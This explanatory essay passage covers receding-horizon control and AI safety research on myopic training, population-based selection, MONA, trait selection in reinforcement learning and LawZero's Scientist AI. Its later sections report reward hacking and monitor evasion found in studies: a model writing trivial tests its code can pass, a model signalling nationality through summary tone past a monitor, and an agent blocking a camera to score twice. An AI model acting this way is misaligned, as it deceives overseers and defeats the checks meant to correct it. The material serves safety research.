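In a minimal example, the planner tries to bring a single number *x* to zero. At each step it chooses a number *u*, and *x* becomes *x* + *u*. The penalty for the step is *x*² + *u*², where *x* is the value before the move, so the penalty grows with both the distance from zero and the size of the move.

A planner that looks one step ahead and minimizes *x*² + *u*², where *x* is the state and *u* is the move, never moves. The plan is over by the time the move changes *x*, so any move would only increase the sum. Repeating this plan a million times leaves *x* where it started, so repetition alone doesn't give the planner foresight.

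A two-step plan is long enough for moving to lower the total. The second move is zero, for the reason just given, so the planner minimizes *x*² + *u*² + (*x* + *u*)², which is smallest at *u* = −*x*/2. The plan is to move *x* halfway to zero and then leave it there, for a planned total of 1.5*x*². If *x* starts at 8 and the computer carries out this plan once, *x* moves to 4 and stays there, and every later step adds another 16 to the total.

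In the loop, the computer moves to 4 and plans again. The new plan is to go halfway from 4, to 2, and later plans take *x* to 1, then 0.5. No plan covers more than half the remaining distance. Each step has a cost of *x*² + (*x*/2)² = 1.25*x*², and the next step's cost is a quarter of that, so the total over an endless run is 1.25*x*²/(1 − 1/4), or 1.667 times the starting *x*².

The minimum for any controller, even one with an infinite horizon, is 1.618*x*², reached by always choosing *u* = −0.618*x*. The two-step loop is therefore only 3 percent above the minimum. With a three-step plan, the difference falls below a tenth of a percent.

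Nothing unexpected has happened yet, so a long plan made once would have done just as well. But if a gust of wind pushes *x* up by 7 after the loop has brought it from 8 down to 1, the sensors read 8 and the loop starts halving again. With the two-step plan carried out only once, *x* was resting at 4, and the same gust leaves it at 11. Even the perfect infinite plan fails if the computer fixes all its moves at the start, because those moves add up to −8 and *x* ends up 7 away from zero. The loop corrects for the gust because it measures *x* again, which neither fixed plan does.

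### A condition on one step that limits the cost of the whole run

The total was easy to calculate here because *x* halves every time. For most real systems nobody can add up an infinite run like this. Grüne and Rantzer (2008), in *On the infinite horizon performance of receding horizon controllers*, found a condition on single steps that is enough to limit the total. Let V(*x*) be the cost of the best plan of the chosen length from *x*, let *l* be the cost of the one step that the loop carries out, and let *x*⁺ be the state after that step. Suppose there is a number α, above 0 and at most 1, for which

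V(*x*) ≥ V(*x*⁺) + α*l*

holds in every state. Then the loop's total cost is at most V(*x*)/α, however long it runs.

By the inequality, each step lowers the planned cost by at least α times that step's cost. The planned cost starts at V(*x*) and can't fall below zero, so α times the total cost of all the steps can't exceed V(*x*).

In the example, the two-step plan costs 1.5*x*² before the move. The move halves *x*, so the new plan costs 0.375*x*², which is 1.125*x*² less. The step itself costs 1.25*x*², so α is 1.125/1.25 = 0.9. The bound is 1.5*x*²/0.9, or 1.667*x*², which is exactly what the loop costs because α is the same at every position. In general the bound is looser. A finite plan never costs more than the infinite optimum, so an α of 0.9 also guarantees that the loop costs at most 11 percent more than the best possible controller.

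For the one-step planner, the planned cost is *x*² both before and after the step, so no α above zero satisfies the condition. There is therefore no guarantee, which is correct because this controller never moves.

This check is stronger than the one Linux applies to eBPF programs, which proves that a single run stops but doesn't limit the total over all runs. The inequality limits the total because it accounts for the state that each step leaves for the next. It is also harder to establish, because an engineer must know how the outside world responds to each action, while the eBPF verifier only has to examine the program.

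### How the score can contain the long horizon

The mathematician Richard Bellman showed in the 1950s that a planner doesn't need a long plan to act with long foresight. His method uses a value function, which gives for every state the lowest total cost from there onwards, for ever. In the example it is 1.618*x*². A one-step planner can add this to its score for the place where it will land, so that it minimizes

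*x*² + *u*² + 1.618(*x* + *u*)²

The minimum is at *u* = −(1.618/2.618)*x*, or −0.618*x*. That is the infinite-horizon optimum, from a planner that looks a single move ahead.

The two-step planner already worked this way. Its second step only added (*x* + *u*)² to the sum, so it behaves exactly like a one-step planner that scores the next state by its squared distance from zero. In general, an engineer can replace any number of later planning steps with a suitable score on the next state. Limiting how many steps a system plans ahead therefore doesn't limit how far ahead its behaviour aims, unless someone also examines the score. The same problem arises when people train an AI system only on approval of single steps, because the approver may be thinking far ahead.

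The score doesn't have to be very accurate either. Suppose the score is 2*x*² instead of 1.618*x*², which is 24 percent too high. The one-step planner then chooses *u* = −0.667*x*, and the loop's total cost is 1.625*x*², less than half a percent above the optimum. Grüne and Rantzer proved more generally that if in every state some action lowers the score by at least the cost of the step, the loop's total cost exceeds the optimum by no more than the largest gap between the score and the true value function. Here that bound is 0.382*x*², and the actual excess is 0.007*x*².

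Kunisch and Pfeiffer (2018), in *The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control*, studied a class of much harder problems and replaced the true value function with a polynomial approximation. The error in the resulting control shrank as the approximation improved, and shrank exponentially as the planning horizon grew. An engineer can therefore make up for a poor approximation with longer plans, or use shorter plans when the approximation is good.

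Outside textbook examples, people rarely know the value function, so they have to estimate it. Reinforcement learning often does this by training a neural network on the costs or rewards that followed each state. The network's weights then encode the long horizon, and someone who read the planning code would find only a one-step search.

### When replanning fails

In the example, *x* stays the same when the controller does nothing. Grüne and Rantzer also consider an unstable system, in which *x* becomes 2*x* + *u*, so it doubles at every step unless the controller acts. With the same cost, *x*² + *u*², the length of the plan matters much more in this system.

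| Steps in each plan | Next position if *x* stays put by itself | Total cost of the loop | Next position if *x* doubles by itself | Total cost of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* | unlimited | 2*x* | unlimited |
| 2 | 0.5*x* | 1.667*x*² | *x* | unlimited |
| 3 | 0.4*x* | 1.619*x*² | 0.5*x* | 4.333*x*² |
| infinite | 0.382*x* | 1.618*x*² | 0.382*x* | 4.236*x*² |

The two-step loop now pushes just hard enough to cancel the doubling. It holds *x* at 8 forever and incurs a penalty for the effort at every step. With a three-step plan, the loop halves the distance at each step and comes within about 2 percent of the optimum.

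Grüne and Rantzer also give a formula for how long a plan needs to be. Suppose that the best *N*-step plan from any state costs at most γ + 1 times as much as any single step taken there. A large γ means that the trouble ahead is large compared with the cost visible now. The loop then costs at most

(γ + 1)^(*N*−2) / ((γ + 1)^(*N*−2) − γ^*N*)

times the optimum, provided that the denominator is positive. For the doubling system they take γ = 8/3, and the formula calls for 12 steps to guarantee a result within 50 percent of the optimum and 23 steps to come within 1 percent. Three steps already do better than the first of these guarantees, so the formula is very cautious here, and they don't claim that it is tight. Its advantage is that an engineer needs only one workable way of reaching the target to find a γ, and doesn't have to solve the problem first.

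A short horizon can even destabilize a system that would settle by itself. In a standard textbook example, two numbers describe the state, and the penalty depends almost entirely on a weighted difference between them. The five-step plan with the lowest penalty keeps this difference small while both numbers grow, because five steps are too few for the growth itself to add much to the penalty. When the controller replans at every step, deviations grow by about 31 percent per step. With seven-step plans they shrink, though only by about 1 percent per step. Rudolf Kalman warned in 1960 that engineers were wrong to assume an optimal controller must be stable.

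The most worrying failures come from a wrong model. Suppose someone has connected the controls backwards, so that *x* becomes *x* − *u* while the planner still predicts *x* + *u*. Starting from 8, the two-step planner chooses a move of −4, and *x* rises to 12. The next plan starts with a move of −6, which raises *x* to 18, and the one after that raises it to 27. The loop measures the error correctly at every step, but each correction is larger than the last and in the wrong direction. If the computer had carried out the first plan without replanning, *x* would have stopped at 12.

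Smaller errors do much less harm. The two-step loop still converges to zero if its actions have up to four times the predicted effect. The infinite-horizon controller acts more strongly and tolerates only about 3.2 times the predicted effect, so looking further ahead leaves less room for error in the model. *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems* (2023) treats this trade-off more generally for linear systems, deriving an upper bound on the loop's cost when both the model and the value function contain errors. Depending on which error is larger, the bound can be lowest for a one-step horizon or an infinite one. This makes sense, since a one-step planner relies mainly on its value function and a long plan relies mainly on its model.

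### A target that stays where it is

Like the toy loop that settles at 1,000, this loop has a fixed target and no stopping rule. Once *x* is close to zero, further calls only keep it there, so the loop runs indefinitely without becoming an open-ended optimizer.

The total effort can still grow without limit if disturbances keep moving *x*. A gust that moves *x* from 0 to 7 adds about 82 to the two-step loop's total before *x* settles again, and a thousand such gusts, far enough apart, add about 82,000.

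As with the toy loop, limiting the size of each move would only slow this loop down. A cumulative limit of three calls would stop it with *x* at 1, and *x* would then stay at 8 after the later gust. Asking a person to approve each plan might not reveal much, since every plan is to go halfway and stay there.

The safety of stopping the loop depends on what the system does without control. In the doubling system, if the controller runs out of calls when *x* is 1, *x* grows to 2, 4, 8 and beyond. An engineer who sets a budget for such a loop also has to provide something that takes over when the budget runs out.

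### Language-model agents that replan

The scaffold around a language model can call the model once for a complete plan and carry it out, or call it again as results come in. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches and describes the setup as model predictive control. The instructions in the prompt serve as the cost function, and the language model's knowledge of the physical world as the predictive model.

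A robot arm had to pack or sort objects on a table in an order that satisfied several rules, such as placing the lemon before the soup can. The researchers tested three models (GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash and Llama-4-Maverick-17B) on four tasks, with 50 random starting arrangements for each combination. Nothing on the table moved unless the arm moved it, so there were no outside disturbances to correct. Both kinds of planner began with the same plan, and the simplest replanner could request one new plan if an action failed.

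That single extra plan helped in all 12 combinations of task and model. The share of trials in which every object reached its proper place rose by 21.7 percentage points on average, and seven of the 12 differences were statistically significant. Some of this gain must come from having a second attempt. The table was static, so the loop was correcting the model's own mistakes.

More frequent replanning helped some models a lot. When Gemini had to put fruit on a plate and everything else in a basket, it completed 24 percent of trials with a single plan and 65 percent when it replanned after a failure. This rose to 77 percent when it also replanned halfway through, and to 90 percent when it replanned after every two actions. But when Llama had to pack coloured boxes, it completed 71 percent of trials with a single plan, 80 percent when it replanned after a failure, and only 31 percent when it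 replanned after every two actions. Replanning after every two actions gave the best completion rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but the advantage was significant in only two.

The loop was much better at correcting failed placements than broken ordering rules. On the fruit task, one extra plan raised the share of trials in which GPT-4.1-mini got every object into place from 69 to 96 percent. The share in which it also obeyed all the ordering rules rose only from 8 to 9 percent. If a planned placement would cause a collision, the robot's software rejects it and the model receives an error. Nothing reports a broken ordering rule, so the model has to detect it without help.

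In the control example, the planner can discard its earlier plans because *x* contains everything it needs. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, though, the positions of the objects alone didn't show what the model had already tried. When they withheld the previous plan and the record of which actions had failed, completion rates fell in 21 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 28 points in those 21. Llama's rate on the fruit task, with a new plan every two actions, fell from 59 percent to zero.

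Frequent replanning is less useful when a task is well defined. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions by looking up facts in databases and documents. Agents that made a full plan and revised it only after a failure were generally as accurate as agents that chose one lookup at a time, and they typically used a third to a half as many tokens. The step-by-step agents also got stuck more often. On one set of questions, Gemini-3-Flash repeated the same lookup in 45.5 percent of cases when working step by step and 5.9 percent when making full plans. Both kinds of agent could replan, so the result is about how often to replan and doesn't support leaving a plan unrevised.

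In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied how often agents replanned. They had Llama-3.3-70B play Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, and search for a route through a partly hidden network. In both tasks, agents that replanned at intermediate intervals did better than those that replanned at every step or never. In the network, replanning at every step led to the most backtracking. An exact planner avoids this problem in the halving example because each new plan points the same way as the last. A language model may choose one reasonable route at one step and a different one at the next, and an agent that keeps switching makes little progress.

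The researchers then trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, to decide for itself when to make a new plan, though the scaffold still called it for every action. The smaller model scored slightly higher than the large one in Crafter (0.387 against 0.379) and produced 85 percent fewer tokens.

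## Short-sighted learners inside a longer selection process

Engineers choose how far ahead a controller plans. When a system learns from rewards instead, its developers can try to make it short-sighted by limiting which rewards train it. In reinforcement learning, a number called the discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count. A reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one, so with γ = 0.9, rewards one and two steps away have weights of 0.9 and 0.81. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call the learner myopic.

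Myopic training is one way to try to stop a system from changing the world for its own later benefit. A news recommender that learns only from whether it predicted the current click gains nothing now by changing what readers will like next month. But developers often train many learners and keep the ones that do best, which places each short-sighted learner inside a longer selection process. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether such a process can bring back far-sighted behaviour.

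Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a police department might send officers where a model forecasts crime, then retrain the model on the arrests they make there. Similarly, a recommender can become more accurate by predicting its readers better or by making them easier to predict. The incentive to change the readers is hidden if the learner doesn't act on it, and a new learning method reveals the incentive if learners then start to do so.

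### A game against one's past self

The main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that move and the previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did last time, defecting now earns 1/2 more than cooperating but lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating therefore gives a higher discounted return for a learner with γ above 1/2, but never for a myopic one.

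In this test, cooperating means accepting a loss now to put the world in a more profitable state later, which is the behaviour the designers don't want. A learner passes if it defects, so the usual moral associations of "cooperate" and "defect" are misleading here.

The test for supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict given answers, uses two random numbers that both average zero. The best prediction for each is 0. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts 0 then has an average squared error of 2 per round. A learner that keeps predicting just over 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to its error on that number and removes the error of 1 on the other, for a total of about 1.25. Ordinary training never produces this strategy,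 because in any single round a prediction of 0.5 is worse than a prediction of 0.

Learners that trained on their own passed both tests almost every time. In these settings, myopic training did what its designers hoped.

### Copying the best fifth over the worst fifth

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method that trains many learners in parallel and periodically ranks them. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The interval is the number of training steps between rankings. Each learner still trained with γ = 0, and the ranking in the game used only the reward from the last step of the interval.

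Many learners now failed, cooperating in the game and making the deliberately bad prediction in the prediction task. This happened more often with large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner that the method can copy. It also happened more often with short intervals, because more frequent copying has more chances to counteract each learner's own training. A designer trying to keep everything short-term might well have chosen the shortest interval and made the problem worse.

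A ranking based on one step can favour cooperation. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability *p* at every step. Its average reward is *p* for having cooperated last time, minus *p*/2 for cooperating now, minus 1/2, which comes to (*p* − 1)/2. A learner that cooperates 90 percent of the time averages −0.05 per step, while one that cooperates 10 percent of the time averages −0.45. Each learner's own training still favours defecting, because it compares two moves that follow the same past. The ranking compares learners with different pasts, and learners that usually cooperate rank higher because they are more likely to have cooperated on the previous step.

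### Two ways for the long term to get back in

The researchers suspected that two separate mechanisms were involved, so they looked for an algorithm with only one of them. The more obvious mechanism is that the outer process optimizes over a longer time than the learner does. To isolate it, they replaced the copying with a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusted the learner to increase its total reward over the whole interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

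Population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, so a longer time-scale can't be the whole explanation. The other mechanism is a correlation between a learner's current and past actions. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so it tends to have a higher reward from that earlier cooperation.

In an example from the paper's appendix, five learners all cooperate and earn 0 each, and the method ranks them after every step. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, the highest reward, so the method copies it over one of the cooperators. At the next step the original defector earns −1/2 because it had also defected the step before. The new copy earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had cooperated, and defection spreads only as long as defectors can benefit from another learner's past cooperation in this way. A step later both defectors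 earn −1/2, so the three remaining cooperators rank highest, and within a few more rounds their copies replace the defectors.

Correlation can cause unwanted cooperation even without an outer process. The researchers showed this with Q-learning, in which a learner keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. γ was again 0, each estimate was an average of past rewards, and the learner picked a move at random a tenth of the time. In three of five runs, it settled into cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. While the learner is mostly cooperating, an occasional random defection earns 1/2 and raises the average for defecting. Once the learner switches to defecting, it mostly earns −1/2, so that average falls and it switches back to cooperating.

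This result is more fragile than the other one. In 30 runs, including the original five, ten learners mostly cooperated. The researchers had started each learner in a cooperative state, with one invented memory of a defection that earned −1/2, and without this preparation the learner always came to defect. Where cooperation took hold, it was still there after 50,000 steps, so it wasn't just a passing phase of training. The experiment shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little idea of how often non-myopic behaviour would occur in practice.

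### Readers who become easier to predict

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, most likely from one of the more loyal types. A small neural network, trained only to predict what the reader will click, puts one article at the top of the page. The reader's type then becomes more or less loyal depending on how much it likes that article, and its interest in similar articles always grows.

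The experiment compared 20 learners that trained separately with a group of 20 in which copies of more accurate learners replaced the least accurate fifth every ten steps. Each learner had its own copy of the readership, and the researchers ran the comparison 20 times. Accuracy rose faster with copying, but the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and their interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

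Better predictors might cause larger shifts simply because they are more accurate, so the researchers also compared learners at equal accuracy. Above 60 percent accuracy, learners from the copying process still caused larger shifts than the others, but below that level they caused smaller ones. Apparently a learner has to predict fairly well before selection can favor it for changing its readers.

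The simulation was built so that recommendations would change people, so it can't be used to estimate how strongly real recommendations do. The result also depended on the mix of readers changing faster than their interests. But the experiment does show that copying can strengthen such a shift without any change to the stated goal. The learners were scored only on accuracy throughout, and none of them trained on anything later than the current click. A company that tries twenty versions of a recommender and keeps the most successful ones does this kind of selection by hand, perhaps over months.

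### Moving each learner before it can benefit

If a learner benefits from the state it leaves behind, one remedy is to give that state to another learner, which Krueger and colleagues call context swapping. They run one copy of the environment per learner and move every learner to the next copy after each step. If there are more learners than steps between rankings, no learner returns to the same copy before the next ranking.

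With context swapping, a learner that cooperates in the game loses 1/2 and leaves the resulting benefit to a competitor. Its score falls relative to the competitor's, so the method no longer copies it for cooperating. In both small tests, context swapping brought results nearly back to those of learners without copying, and in every run it stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation. It worked less well with ten learners and a ranking after every step, where cooperation still reached as much as 20 percent.

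The method failed in the news simulation. With copying, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far the readers changed, and without copying, it mainly made learning harder. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies of the readership drift apart, so a good recommendation in one may be a bad one in another. The method also requires several copies of the world that don't influence each other, which are hard to find outside a simulation.

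Limiting the number of ranking rounds would have been cruder. The preference for cooperators would have remained, but it would have affected fewer rounds.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Most useful tasks need some foresight, so a fully myopic learner may not be able to do them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose getting that foresight from an overseer, in a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*). The method, developed at Google DeepMind, targets reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. It is meant for hacks that need several steps, such as disabling a sensor now in order to cheat later, rather than those that take a single action.

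Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action *a* in a situation *s* if the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards is high. MONA replaces the later rewards with approval, so training favours the action that maximizes

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Like a value function in control, *r*ᴬ lets a one-step method act with a long horizon, but the overseer should make this estimate without looking at what the action led to.

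The paper proves that this removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards. An action that sets up a cheat three steps later earns no reward for doing so unless the overseer already thinks the action is a good idea. The learner still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

MONA was tested in three environments. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which was rewarded for passing those tests. An automated judge also scored whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were too simple, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then wrote code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same rewards, but the reward for the code no longer trained the test-writing step.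 The model's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

In the second environment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers generated the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. Given a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. The monitor gave almost no penalty in either case. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the results,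 and the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

The last environment is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), by independent researcher Nathan Heath, reports final figures taken from the project's published data. With ordinary training, the hacking rate was 91.5 percent and the agent did the intended task 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA, the rates were 0.0 and 99.9 percent. When Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the training horizon in this environment, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even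 with a lot of noise they could find a horizon at which it succeeded without cheating.

### What MONA gives up

MONA almost always lowers measured reward, because it doesn't maximize the total. In the programming task this didn't matter, since the missing reward had come from easy tests. But if the reward is accurate, MONA can exclude good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer who shared the players' first impression would have trained the program not to play it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but thought it would be useful for training much stronger ones.

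The method also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to keep steps small enough for someone to judge, which may be difficult if a very capable system can do serious harm in one step. The method only removes the reward for a long cheat, so a model might still carry one out for some other reason. Ngo had earlier criticized myopic training partly because a network might learn to plan ahead internally anyway.

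The proof covers only the reward that trains each action. Suppose developers trained twenty MONA agents on the box task and repeatedly kept the ones with the highest total reward. An agent that happened to block the camera would score about twice as much as one that didn't, so selection would favour it, just as population-based training favoured cooperators. To keep the protection, the developers would have to base selection, as well as training, on something other than the outcome.

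### When approval depends on what happened

An overseer could try to make better estimates by checking how things turn out. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They froze a copy of a model so that it no longer learned, had it make the loan decision from each summary, and used the quality of that decision as the approval for the summary. The model in training could no longer coordinate with its own later self, but it soon learned to coordinate with the frozen copy, again conveying nationality through the tone of the summary. The approval had brought back the long-term incentive, even though the training was as myopic as before.

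The researchers think that safety declines gradually as approval depends more on results. It is safest if the overseer predicts how they would complete the task themselves and approves only actions that would help. An overseer could instead ask a prediction market, but its traders might notice that a summary secretly reveals nationality and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then unknowingly approve the cheat. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the agent finish the task and bases approval on the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Consequence-invariant training, part of the Scientist AI proposal, is a related attempt to keep an output's effects out of the training signal.

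Approval from people is slow and expensive, so developers would probably want to train a second model to supply it. Heath tried this on the box task, with a model that estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour or to a hack. The best version produced no hacking, but its agent did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety because the agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has had little opportunity to learn to block the camera first.

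### Traits that spread from one episode to the next

Reinforcement learning can also act as a longer selection process around single tasks. For a language model, an episode ends once the model's answer is scored, and the next one begins with a different problem and no memory of the last. But the updated weights carry over, so any habit that tends to go with high scores becomes a little more common.

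*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states this as a general rule: training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. How common the pattern was at the start also matters. A "motivation" in this model can be as minor as a tendency to close every bracket, so the rule can apply to a system that has no long-term plan.

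Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers contain some trait, and these answers score 0.05 higher on average than the rest. In a simple version of the replicator equation, which biologists use to model competing types in a population, each round of training multiplies the odds of the trait by exp(0.05), or about 1.05. The trait's share rises from 10 percent to 23 percent after 20 rounds and 94 percent after 100. The advantage is too small to notice in any one episode, and nobody has rewarded a plan that spans more than one episode. Capping the number of rounds would limit how far the trait spreads, but it would also limit everything useful that the model learns.

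The trait doesn't have to cause the higher score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait's average level to its correlation with reproductive success. The paper describes training a small artificial system in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action, while varying how strongly an otherwise irrelevant trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation tracked these changes very well. In the game against one's past self, cooperation benefits from a similar correlation between a learner's present move and the past move that earned its reward.

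The arithmetic has had some success with real language models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a replicator equation with one learning constant, which the developers fitted to a single training run. Its predictions of how much each part of the reward would rise correlated with the actual gains at 0.79 across 318 runs. The same approach also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, using only measurements from before reinforcement learning began. If this works for other models, developers could check whether a harmful trait has an advantage before they start a long run.

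In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They want to replace the mostly verbal arguments about which traits training favours, and to identify which pressure to change when a harmful trait spreads.

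One trait that worries some researchers is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that instead of the task. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more varied training makes this more likely, because thinking about the grader can help on every kind of problem, while a specialized trick helps on only one. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. This is a problem for developers, who use varied training to make models generally useful.

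The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo and OpenAI reported that later training checkpoints of o3 sided more with the grader when they had learned that the grader's preferences differed from those of another authority, such as the users. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to say which part of the training explains the different results, but the Olmo result counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning on scored tasks will turn a model into a reward-seeker.

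## Scientist AI, a predictor without memory, and the software around it

Scientist AI is a design for a very capable AI that predicts the world but has no preferences about what happens. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to the autonomous agents that AI companies are building. They want to use it to help human scientists, block harmful actions by less trustworthy AI agents, and help design even more capable systems. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, is developing the design. In mid-2026 it published a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous version.

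The core of the design is a predictor that takes some context and a statement, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", and returns a probability. The ideal predictor would average the predictions of every theory that could explain its data, weighting each theory by its simplicity and by how well it explains the data. If two theories have equal weight, and one gives a new drug a 90 percent chance of working while the other gives it 20 percent, the answer is 55 percent. Statisticians call this ideal the Bayesian posterior. Nobody has enough computing power to calculate it exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it.

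The predictor is also stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one question to the next. Bengio and colleagues describe each call as a "fresh instance", so the same question always gets the same answer. They don't want it to build a picture of its own situation over many calls, which could support hidden goals.

### "Someone claimed X" and "X is true"

Language models learn from texts by people with goals, so they can produce characters with goals. LawZero tries to prevent this by rewriting the training data so that every record is either a fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or a report that a particular source said something. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a record that the society stated this in 2025. The record is true even though the claim is false. The predictor has to estimate separately how likely the claim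 is to be true, treating its truth as one possible explanation for why the society made it.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical internet full of texts saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on these texts would tend to repeat the claim, while a model trained on the rewritten records would mainly learn more about the people who make it.

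Users can phrase a question to ask either whether X is true or what some person would say about X. Outside mathematics and science, nearly all the records are claims, so the predictor gets few direct examples of the factual form. LawZero assumes the predictor will still learn what that form means, and suggests testing this by checking, for instance, whether the answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates the question.

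Even a factual question about an agent can bring goals back in. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of asking what an expert chemist would do to synthesize LSD. A truthful answer would be a plan, so they would not let the public ask about the behaviour of agents.

### Training that ignores what the answers cause

LawZero's other main rule is consequence invariance, which forbids any training signal that rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its answers. Training uses a fixed dataset and changes only the network. The rule also covers choosing among saved versions of the network, because selection of this kind brought back far-sighted behaviour in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, but training never favours it for causing one effect over another.

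One of LawZero's examples shows that accuracy alone would not be enough. A number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the predictor announces a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the number will move up, that becomes the actual probability, so any forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could announce 3/4 whenever the number is below 1,000 and 1/4 whenever it is above. The number would then reach 1,000 after about 2,000 steps and stay close to it, although the predictor has no memory and all its forecasts are accurate.

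Consequence invariance addresses this through symmetry. Training must treat two futures alike if they were equally likely beforehand, so it can't favour upward moves over downward ones. A predictor with the same symmetry can pull the number towards 1,000 on one side of zero only if it pulls equally hard towards −1,000 on the other, so it can't bring the number to 1,000 from every starting point.

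Even with this protection, the LawZero team points out, the predictor could still hold the number near 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. It could also steer the number towards 1,000 when it is positive and towards −1,000 when it is negative, with chance deciding which target it steers towards. The team also requires only the training process to be symmetric, because a network with random starting weights will always make some lopsided errors. How much the rule protects in practice depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the team has not analysed.

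### A bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor

LawZero's central result is the inequality

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The designers define "dangerous" in terms of a specific harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They put the predictor behind a guardrail, which withholds answers that seem too risky. The predictor is dangerous if using it with the guardrail still raises the log-odds of the event by more than a chosen threshold, compared with never answering. The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).

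The team then sorts all possible predictors into bands of similar training loss, a measure of their overall distance from the ideal. R_shell is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous share within any band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million at every stage of training.

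In the proof, training moves predictors from band to band, but the dangerous share of every band stays at or below C_bad × R_shell, so the share across all bands does too. Showing that the two factors are small is harder, and the team has arguments for it but no proof.

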